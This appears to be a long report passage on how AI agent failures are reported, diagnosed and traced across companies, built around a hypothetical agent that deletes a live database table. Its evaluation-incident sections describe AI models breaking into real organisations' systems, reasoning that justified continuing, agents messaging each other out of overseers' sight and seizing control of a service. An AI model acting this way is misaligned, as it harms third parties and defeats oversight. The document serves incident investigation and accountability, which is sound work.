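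The shop could easily leave out even the name. If the engineer wrote that "the AI deleted a live table", the developer might try a similar request and see the model behave sensibly. That test would show little, because it would lack the product company's instructions, the misleading tool description and the list of tables. Even with the same prompt, the model might answer differently the second time.

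Longer forms could collect more of this, but people are less likely to complete them. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form has seven. Longpre and colleagues found that people who report flaws generally prefer simple forms, while people who receive the reports prefer detailed ones. A session ID would help both, because it takes one field and can lead to a complete log if the log still exists and the developer can read it.

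### Security disclosure programmes

Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security flaws, sometimes for a reward called a bug bounty. AI developers have adopted this practice mainly for attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. For jailbreaks related to weapons such as bioweapons, both companies required researchers to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and get permission before sharing their findings elsewhere.

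Other developers directed such reports to general feedback channels. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that produced instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A shop reporting something less serious, such as a missing table, has little reason to expect a personal reply from the same address, though this is one researcher's experience with one company.

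The shop's report would probably fall outside these programmes anyway, since nobody attacked the agent. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, similarly separates security vulnerabilities from "behavioral flaws", such as patterns that make a system unreliable. Transluce puts most of the problems it finds in the second category. For security vulnerabilities, it follows the usual practice of warning the developer before publishing.

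Opening the programmes to every agent failure could overwhelm the staff who read the reports. GitHub restructured its bug bounty in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, and now runs a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

### Proposals for a standard flaw report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, proposes three changes. Researchers would use a standard report that makes flaws easier to reproduce. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than security, with legal protection for people who investigate in good faith. A shared system would send each report to every organisation the flaw might affect. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a system could use tags to direct reports. Meta, for example, could subscribe to the tag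 for its Llama 3.3 model.

FLARE-AI, which some of the same researchers released in July 2026, puts much of this into practice. It requires six fields and offers up to 30, showing people only the questions that apply to their case. Reporters can include a session ID and send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. In the shop's case, the engineer could send the same report to the product company and the model developer, without relying on the product company to pass the complaint on.

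There are several objections:

- **Security.** A central collection of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but every recipient still holds a copy.
- **Volume.** Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood the system. They suggested software that detects similar reports, which might also merge failures that look alike but have different causes.
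- **Missing knowledge.** Academic researchers doubted that reporters could say whether training data or a system prompt caused a flaw. The shop's engineer certainly couldn't, so such questions would mostly collect guesses.
- **Unequal benefits.** Large companies can more easily connect their systems to FLARE-AI's machine-readable reports than small ones can.

Legal protection is also harder to provide for agents with parts from several companies. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, introduced a standard pledge that companies can make to researchers, which includes not taking legal action over good-faith AI research. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the pledge covers only systems owned or controlled by the company making it. A researcher testing the shop's agent might therefore need separate pledges from the product company, the model developer and the database host.

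Developers had adopted little of this by mid-2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on FLARE-AI's design, but *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It is unclear whether any model developer was accepting reports through it by the end of 2026.

Anthropic has adopted some of the 2025 ideas in one narrow programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. Ordinary agent failures have not created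 comparable pressure.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) goes further. It invited comments in August 2026 on a confidential exchange where companies would share evidence about AI security incidents with each other. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls and permissions, and would report certain near misses as well as incidents. These records could answer many questions that a user's complaint leaves open. But the incidents listed in the draft concern unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information and continued probing of live systems. The shop's agent had permission to use the database, so its mistake would probably not qualify.

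### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database contained 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That is about four reports per incident, but the reports may not be independent. Several news articles about PocketOS, for example, relied on Crane's original post.

Databases that depend on the news also miss most ordinary failures. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, argues that technical incidents are less likely to appear because journalists favour stories that are novel, emotional or involve serious harm. It also notes that a report can take months to enter a database, which is longer than many logs are kept.

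Counting incidents is also difficult. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the monitor processes articles in four-day windows, but coverage can continue for months or years. The monitor may therefore count one widely discussed failure as several incidents, and it misses thousands of unreported ones.

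An analysis of incidents can also leave out the model developer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial disclosures. It linked each incident to the AI system's provider and deployer, but not to the company that supplied a general-purpose model inside the system. Including those companies did not change the study's results, but anyone looking for a pattern in one model's mistakes would need incidents to be linked to the model's supplier.

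The databases' biggest limitation is that they seldom have the agent's logs. Journalists work mainly from what users and companies choose to publish, and companies have good reasons to withhold prompts and reasoning that may contain private information. Ezell and colleagues note that the databases also lack details of the system and its tools. Database editors can still classify a failure by its likely technical cause, but only broadly. For example, they attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias" without establishing whether the fault lay in the training text or in the instructions given to the people who rated its answers.

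*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) tries to improve on this by requiring information about how an agent failed, which general databases leave optional or omit. This would make incidents easier to compare, but only if someone has the evidence to fill in the required fields. For the shop's table, a news article could supply the date, the damage and the agent's name. Someone would still need the session log to find out why the model chose that table, and the settings page to see the wrong address.

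## Telling a fault in the model from a fault around it

Suppose the model developer receives a full report about the shop's table, with the session log and the settings page attached. Someone still has to decide what went wrong, because several things contributed. The model made only a cursory check of the table, the tool description was misleading, the address was wrong, and the scaffold ran the statement without checking where it was going. Correcting any one of these might have saved the table.

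### Possible causes and who has the evidence

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are training and design choices that stay the same between uses, such as the training data, the standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to a task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with too many permissions or false information on a web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observes its inputs, understands them, chooses an action or carries it out, though the term doesn't assume that a model thinks as a person does.

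System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the harm. In the shop's case, the wrong address and the misleading description are contextual factors, and the missing check in the scaffold is a system factor. Treating an idle table as an unused one is an error of understanding. Something in the model's training may have made that error likely, but investigators can't identify it from the session log.

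Ezell and colleagues also list the information an investigator needs to test for each kind of cause. The table below shows which parties would normally have the main items in a case like the shop's, where the product company buys access to the model through the developer's own API.

| Information | Causes it helps to test | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Product company, model developer |
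| User's request and outside text | Contextual | Product company, model developer; the user has the request |
| Logs from inside the scaffold | System | Product company |
| Raw reasoning | All three | Model developer |
| Responses and tool calls | All three | Product company, model developer |
| Records of changes to the model | System | Model developer |
| Records of changes to the scaffold | System | Product company |
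| Tool's documentation, errors and state | Contextual | Tool provider, and the product company for tools it wrote |
| Permissions and accounts given to the agent | Contextual | User, product company |

No party can test every explanation alone, so each company is likely to find only the faults that its own records can reveal.

Even a company with all the records may not find a definite cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had the model and its training history, but could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem.

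### Serving faults that looked like noise

A fault can also lie in serving, the hardware and software that run the model and return its output. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic eventually found three bugs in its serving infrastructure, which ran on three hardware platforms. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went wrong.

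With faults like these, two users can send the same prompt and one can get a good answer while the other gets a bad one, depending on which machines handle their requests. The bugs also produced different symptoms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, reports that the company had no clear way to connect complaints posted online with its recent infrastructure changes.

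Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why the search was difficult. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't freely examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

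Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's entry on the company's status page, reported on 12 September that Anthropic had identified the root causes and deployed a mitigation for each. Earlier that evening, the company had discovered that one of the bugs also affected Claude Opus 3.

A product company could not have distinguished a faulty machine from an unannounced change to the model, though each would have needed a different remedy. If it had rewritten its prompts to suit a changed model, the work would have been wasted once Anthropic repaired the machines.

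### Product changes that looked like a weaker model

In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating new complaints that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in its products, including Claude Code:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. It reversed the change after 34 days, when users said they preferred better answers.
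- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude continued working without the record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days.
- On 16 April it told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, at most 100 in a final response. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made Claude's coding worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

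The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad decline in the model. Anthropic could quickly rule out a fault in the model because it confirmed that its API and serving systems were unaffected, which left the product as the remaining possible source.

Finding the fault within the product took longer, even though Anthropic owned every part of it. Code reviews and several kinds of automated test missed the bug in the second change. Many staff used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause. The word limits had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic identified their effect only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed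 a 3% drop.

The investigation would have been harder if another company had made the product. All three changes left signs in the requests that reached the API: a lower effort setting, an instruction to discard earlier reasoning, and the word limits in the prompt. But Anthropic could not have known from those requests that repeatedly discarding the reasoning was a bug, since a customer might do so to save money. Users would probably have blamed Claude, and Anthropic might have searched for a fault in a model that was working normally.

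### The 2026 evaluation incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. The earliest incident dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months.

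A partner company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the companies, the environments were connected to it and neither company knew. Anthropic had transcripts in which Claude encountered real websites, Irregular had the misconfigured environment, and the affected organisations had the traffic. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

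Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have examined their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Either could also have tested the connections before the evaluations began. Finding the fault this way would have taken much less effort than reading transcripts, because it required no judgement about Claude's behaviour.

The first review also missed an incident from January because the AI agent it relied on to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the search. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

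### How Anthropic revised its diagnosis

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its main evidence was Claude's chain of thought, in which Claude repeatedly described real systems as part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

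The revision relied heavily on resampling. Researchers stop a transcript at a chosen point, edit what the model has seen, let the model continue many times, and count how often it takes the action in question. This can show how likely the single continuation recorded in the transcript was and which evidence affected it.

Claude Mythos 5 was the model in the most serious incident. If it had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have stopped it. When researchers added such signs at one decision point, the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, and even then it looked for a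 simulated alternative in 22% of continuations.

A second experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the system was real. Researchers showed each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. The earlier conversation therefore seems to have changed how the model interpreted the evidence.

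Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. In the original run, it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against it (69% before and 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit prohibition in the user's message reduced it to zero. These results suggest that Opus 4.7 was mistaken about what it was permitted to do. Mythos 5 also responded to an explicit instruction about which systems it could use, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the instruction came last in the conversation, and in 40% when the instruction came three turns earlier.

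The third model, an unreleased research model, recognised a real company and stopped, which Anthropic treated in July as a hopeful sign. When researchers replayed up to ten actions from the same point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original outcome may have been lucky. A developer that had received only the original transcript could easily have concluded that the model's judgement was sound.

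Resampling has weaknesses. In the longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the tool results, which may have differed from what the real systems would have returned. The transcripts already contained earlier actions that could encourage the model to continue. Anthropic also used models to classify most of the responses. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the exact rates. This is reasonable because a consistently strict or lenient classifier would affect both sides of a comparison.

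The misconfiguration still mattered, since Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But given the September findings, fixing the isolation would not be enough, because the model might still act just as recklessly somewhere else.

To look for a cause in training, Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version that shared the first part of its training but then got more tasks that reward respecting limits. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the final model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. Anthropic concluded that removing some of these tasks had probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but it didn't find a single root cause.

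Outsiders could not have run most of these experiments. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic to publish a full timeline and its resampling results. METR had access to transcripts and employees under an agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks. An independent investigation is particularly useful because the July diagnosis was the more favorable one for Anthropic's models.

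### Testing an ordinary failure

Similar tests could help explain the shop's deletion. The simplest is to replay the prompt the model had just before the DROP TABLE statement, perhaps 100 times, and count the deletions. If the model deletes the table 90 times, the behaviour is systematic. If it does so once, the shop was unlucky, although a 1% rate could still affect many customers.

The model developer can run this test if it still has the log, and it can include the raw reasoning. The product company can resend its stored prompt, with the encrypted reasoning attached, as long as the developer still offers that version of the model. The shop can't run the test because it never had the full prompt.

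A tester can then change one part of the prompt, for example by correcting the tool description to say "live database". If deletions fall from 90 in 100 to two, the model responds sensibly to accurate information and the main fault is outside the model. If they stay near 90, the model would delete tables even when told the database is live, and the model's developer has a serious problem to fix.

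Either company can edit the description, but only the product company can run the corrected tool code. Only the shop or its database host can supply a copy of the database from before the deletion, and without it the developer would have to make up the tool results.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "differential testing" for rerunning the same task after a controlled change to the agent, the harness or the environment. It warns that investigators who don't also check their own test equipment may mistake a measurement error for a failure of the model.

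Testing one change at a time can also miss faults caused by a combination of changes. Suppose two new instructions are harmless separately but together cause an agent to fail 3% more tasks. A tester who adds each instruction separately to the old prompt will find nothing wrong, but one who removes either instruction from the new prompt will see the extra failures disappear. Anthropic used removal in its April investigation, which let it detect an instruction that caused harm partly in combination with others.

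Running the same model in another scaffold is a broader test. If the model deletes the table in the product company's agent but not in the developer's own product, the product company's scaffold is the likelier cause. A deletion in both would point towards the model. The developer can easily run this test if it sells an agent, and the product company can build a minimal scaffold. The shop could try the task on a copy of its data in a rival product that uses the same model. But the two products would probably differ in their instructions, tools and settings, so the result would suggest a cause but not prove it.

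The reverse test keeps everything else fixed and changes the model. Companies such as Cursor are well placed to run it because they sell models from several developers. But a company that tests only one case can get the wrong impression of a model. When Anthropic gave several models the transcripts from its incidents, Claude Opus 5 declined to continue in every attempt on Mythos 5's transcript but in almost none on the research model's.

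### When a replay differs from the original

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody should attribute an agent's failure to something in its history just by reading the transcript, because something that appears before a failure may be a coincidence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to restore the agent's situation at that point, change only the suspected cause and run the agent again.

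They also show that a restored situation can differ from the original without anyone noticing. They saved 24 states from a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed program in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another. But they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original runs.

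The final result was the same every time, so checking only that would not have revealed the problem. An investigator who ran several copies would also have been wrong to conclude that the replay was accurate because they agreed.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that someone else hosts, because identical requests can produce different answers. Investigators can instead run each version many times and compare how often the failure occurs, as Anthropic did. They also need to replay the unedited history to separate the effect of their edit from the effect of restarting the agent.

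### Can software find the faulty step?

A developer with thousands of reports can't run experiments on all of them, so researchers have tested whether a language model can read a log and identify the fault. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together, such as a planner and a web searcher. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) notes that the best method in the original study named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

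Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable diagnosis impossible in at least 21% of its cases. They collected 220 failures with full inputs, outputs, tool logs and system settings, and gave a model different amounts of this evidence:

| Evidence available | Correct component | Correct step |
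|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and the ability to re-run the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The inputs and settings helped far more than re-running did. This is encouraging for cases like the shop's, since companies can share a record more easily than a working copy of their systems. But even with everything available, the model missed the decisive step about two-thirds of the time. The figures also assume the model had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full trace fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step.

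The correct label can be a matter of judgement. When experts labelled the failures independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues also blame a later checker that failed to catch an earlier mistake it was meant to catch. If the product company's scaffold had included a faulty check for live databases, the scaffold would be to blame under this rule for the shop's deletion, even though the model requested it. The rule is sensible for deciding what to repair, but a product company and a model developer in a dispute might not both accept it.

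*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by creating failures deliberately. The researchers replay a successful run up to a certain step, insert one error and let the run continue. They keep only runs that then fail, so they know which step caused the failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's 12,326 failures cover 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error.

Inserted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three models on 311 runs with inserted errors, all from a text-game agent. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. A simple program that scored the words of each step separately, and could not compare steps, found it in all 311 because it had learned how inserted errors tend to be worded.

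Models trained on the benchmark's labels learned a different shortcut, which was to look for the point where the agent's recorded reasoning stopped. In these runs it stopped after the inserted error, and the models scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. A developer that chose its diagnostic tool by benchmark score could easily pick one that fails on real logs.

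Another benchmark, AFTraj, includes 55 failures that agents made without any interference. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 54.5% of them, while a program that used only the words of one turn found it in 20%. Current models therefore find some real faults by comparing parts of a log, but 55 cases are too few to estimate precisely how often.

These benchmarks can also leave out causes outside the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 45% of the failures in Who&When's hand-built systems ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the run. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark still labels an agent as responsible for these failures. An investigator who relied on such labels could complain to a model developer about reasoning when the immediate problem was the filter and a harness that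 handled the crash badly.

### Diagnosing a fault from other companies' reports

When several companies are involved, an investigator may have only the reports those companies chose to write. Arslan simulated this with a supply chain of six agents, each representing a different company, and hid a fault at one of the first five stages. Another model, acting as auditor, then tried to find the fault from either the agents' reports or the original documents.

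In 59.5% of runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents, no agent named the true source. In those runs, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the documents. Random guessing among the five stages would have been right about 20% of the time. The auditor did worse than chance with the reports because it nearly always chose a stage that one of the agents had blamed.

Arslan then deleted the line in which each agent named a suspected source, but kept the agent's observations. In the same runs, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. But in runs where an agent had named the true source, deleting the line reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. Whether to include the line therefore depends on how often the companies' suspicions are right. In a second simulation, about software delivery, removing wrong suspicions improved accuracy even more, and removing correct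 ones did not clearly reduce it.

The companies here are simulated and the auditor is a model, so the exact figures may not apply to human investigators, but they could be misled in the same way. If the product company begins its report by saying that the model deleted the wrong table, the developer may examine the model's reasoning and never ask for the settings page. An investigator could avoid this by reading the tool description, the address and the log before the product company's explanation.

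## Linking an outcome in the world to a developer's log

An investigator can compare two companies' records only after establishing that they describe the same event. In the shop's case this is fairly easy, because the shop knows which product it used and the product company knows whose model it bought. An outsider harmed by an agent may know neither the product nor the model's developer. The intrusion into Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to link the records, even when both companies have detailed logs and are already in contact.

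### Two investigations of one intrusion

When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and used AI to reconstruct the timeline in hours rather than days. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. The model could have been a hosted one with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight one.

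The agents were OpenAI's and were taking an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

The connection came the next day, from three matches between the companies' evidence:

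- **Credentials.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. It warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response.
- **The outside account.** Hugging Face had come across the same account in its investigation.
- **A hostname.** Hugging Face had also found the network name of one of OpenAI's internal systems.

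Together, the matches made a coincidence unlikely, although each would have been weak evidence alone. Two unrelated intruders could have obtained the same credentials, and OpenAI's hostname could have meant that OpenAI was another victim. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the source on 21 July.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that roughly ten days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation. Nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI suspected its own agents. Once OpenAI had found the credentials, the two companies linked the intrusion to its agents in less than a day.

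A full account still required details from both companies. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that Hugging Face's later report supplied the exact dates of the attack, while OpenAI named software that Hugging Face had described only in general terms. The attack looked like the work of one intruder to Hugging Face, but OpenAI's records showed many agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 700 took part. Knowing that OpenAI was responsible therefore did not establish which agent had taken a particular action.

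### Earlier signals inside OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an internal software service, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar activity in a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

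On 5 July another alert followed an outage of the same service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. But the people leading the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

OpenAI trained the models, ran the evaluation and owned the service, so no contract or privacy rule kept these observations apart. Better identifiers might have helped its staff connect the events, but the staff already knew in June which evaluation was involved. They also needed a rule about who should hear of such behaviour and who could stop the work. OpenAI is now writing one, with set severity levels that trigger a wider response. It estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would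 have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail, and the next failure may look different.

### Session and agent identifiers

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their records using strings that happened to appear in both sets. Companies can also attach identifiers deliberately, before anything goes wrong. The table below lists four kinds of identifier that could help in a case like the shop's.

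| Identifier | Who creates it | Who must keep it or pass it on | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request ID | Model developer | Product company | One request to the model |
| Session ID | Product company | Model developer | Every model request in one run |
| Agent ID | Product company | Tool provider | The agent or product behind an action |
| Trace ID | Usually the product company | Every service involved | The steps of one run across several companies |

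The Anthropic and OpenAI APIs already return a request ID with each response. If the product company had saved the ID that came with the DROP TABLE statement, it could give that ID to the developer, which could then look up the request directly. The log of that request would also contain the engineer's instructions and the list of tables, but not the closing message, which came later. This doesn't work if the product company discarded the ID or the developer has already deleted the log.

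A session ID would identify the whole run. The scaffold would create a random number when the engineer starts the task and send it with every request, including requests from subagents and requests made after the scaffold shortens the conversation. This would solve much of Anthropic's problem with grouping API requests. But the developer would depend on the product company to use the IDs correctly. A scaffold that gave all its users the same ID would merge thousands of unrelated runs into one.

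The database host receives neither number. Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which would indicate to a service such as the host whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. They describe these as a broader form of watermark because identifiers can accompany actions, such as purchases, as well as text, images or audio. If the DROP TABLE statement carried an agent ID, the host could distinguish it from a deletion by one of the shop's engineers, even though the agent and the engineers use the same credentials.

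An agent ID needs a digital signature if services are to trust it, since anyone could copy a plain name. OpenAI began signing the web requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025, which lets a website check that a request came from that product. The signature does not identify the user or session behind the request, so a website with a complaint would still have to give OpenAI the time and details of the request, and OpenAI would have to find the run.

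### Passing trace context between services

Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, lets several services label their records of the same job. A program adds a header to each web request it sends. The header contains a trace ID for the whole job, an ID for the step that sent the request, and a flag showing whether the sender may have recorded that step. Each service that receives the header records its own step and the ID of the step before it, then passes the trace ID on.

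If every company in the shop's case did this, the records would fit together as follows:

1. The scaffold creates the trace ID and records the engineer's request.
2. It calls the model with that ID, and the model developer records the request and the DROP TABLE statement under it.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and records the database's address under the same ID.
4. The database host records the deletion, again under the same ID.

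An investigator with all four records could see that the model asked for a deletion in a test database and that the tool sent it to the live one. In practice, the link could break at almost any step. Trace Context's header is designed for web requests. An ordinary PostgreSQL connection has no place for it, so the tool would have to add the trace ID to the statement as a comment, and the host would have to turn on statement logging.

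Companies also have good reason to ignore identifiers from outside, because an outsider could send misleading ones. A service may therefore start a new trace when a request enters its systems, as the standard allows. The two traces can then be linked only if the service stores the old ID with the new one.

Many systems save only a sample of their traces to reduce costs. If the product company and the database host each independently saved a random 1%, only one run in 10,000 would be in both samples (0.01 × 0.01). They could use the header's flag to save the same traces, but this would let another company influence how much they store.

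Even a perfect trace would end when the agent deleted the table. When a customer tries to redeem points the next morning, a program unrelated to the agent starts a new job with a new trace ID. The two traces share only the name of the missing table, and somebody would have to notice it to connect them.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Even when companies share an ID, they can struggle to read each other's records because they use words such as "session" differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to record what their software does, has published naming conventions for AI systems' records. They cover the model the customer requested, the model that answered, the conversation, the agent, the tool the agent called and the amount of text processed.

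The conventions only describe a format, so whoever writes the scaffold has to record these fields or use a software library that does. If the shop's product company followed the conventions, it would have a well-organised trace, but the model developer and the database host would receive it only if the company shared it.

The standard record may also omit the most useful evidence. The conventions make prompts, responses and tool results optional because they often contain private data, so a trace of the shop's run could show that a database tool ran successfully in 40 milliseconds without including the statement it ran or the address. The project also renamed the field for the model's provider in 2025, so software that looks for only one name can miss records that use the other.

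In late 2026, companies appear to use these tools mainly to follow agents within their own systems, and many monitoring products serve that purpose. Linking records between companies still depends heavily on request IDs and on people sharing what they find. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that no current agent framework produces the records needed to assign responsibility, and that existing records are too coarse to follow a failure across several parties.

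Their standard is much more demanding than a complete trace, however. Hu and colleagues also want to measure how much each party contributed to the harm. They define this as the probability of the harm in the actual run, minus its probability if that party's relevant decisions had been removed or neutralised:

contribution = P(harm | actual run) − P(harm | run without the party's decisions)

Suppose the live table had a 90% chance of deletion in the shop's run. The chance would have been zero if the shop's employee had pasted the right address, or if the product company's scaffold had checked for live databases. The shop and the product company would then each have a contribution of 0.9. These add up to 1.8, so they are not shares of blame. Hu and colleagues scale them afterwards and count only harms that a party could reasonably have foreseen. Their paper is good evidence that joined logs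 are not enough to determine who is responsible, but a framework could fail their test and still record everything an investigator needs to find the wrong address.

### Signed and tamper-evident logs

Joined records are less useful if one company could have changed its own records after the complaint arrived. In the shop's case, the product company might want to remove the line showing that its tool sent a deletion to the live database.

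A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable. Software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, for each entry, and includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation:

hash of entry 40 = H(entry 40, hash of entry 39)

If someone later edits the address in entry 40, that entry's hash changes, and so does every later one. The product company could recalculate them all, so it also has to regularly give the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as the shop. A digital signature on each entry would show which company wrote it.

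This protects an entry only after the company has written it. If the scaffold recorded the live database as a test database, the log would preserve that mistake. A company can also leave an action out of its log from the start, although an entry for that action in the database host's log could reveal the omission.

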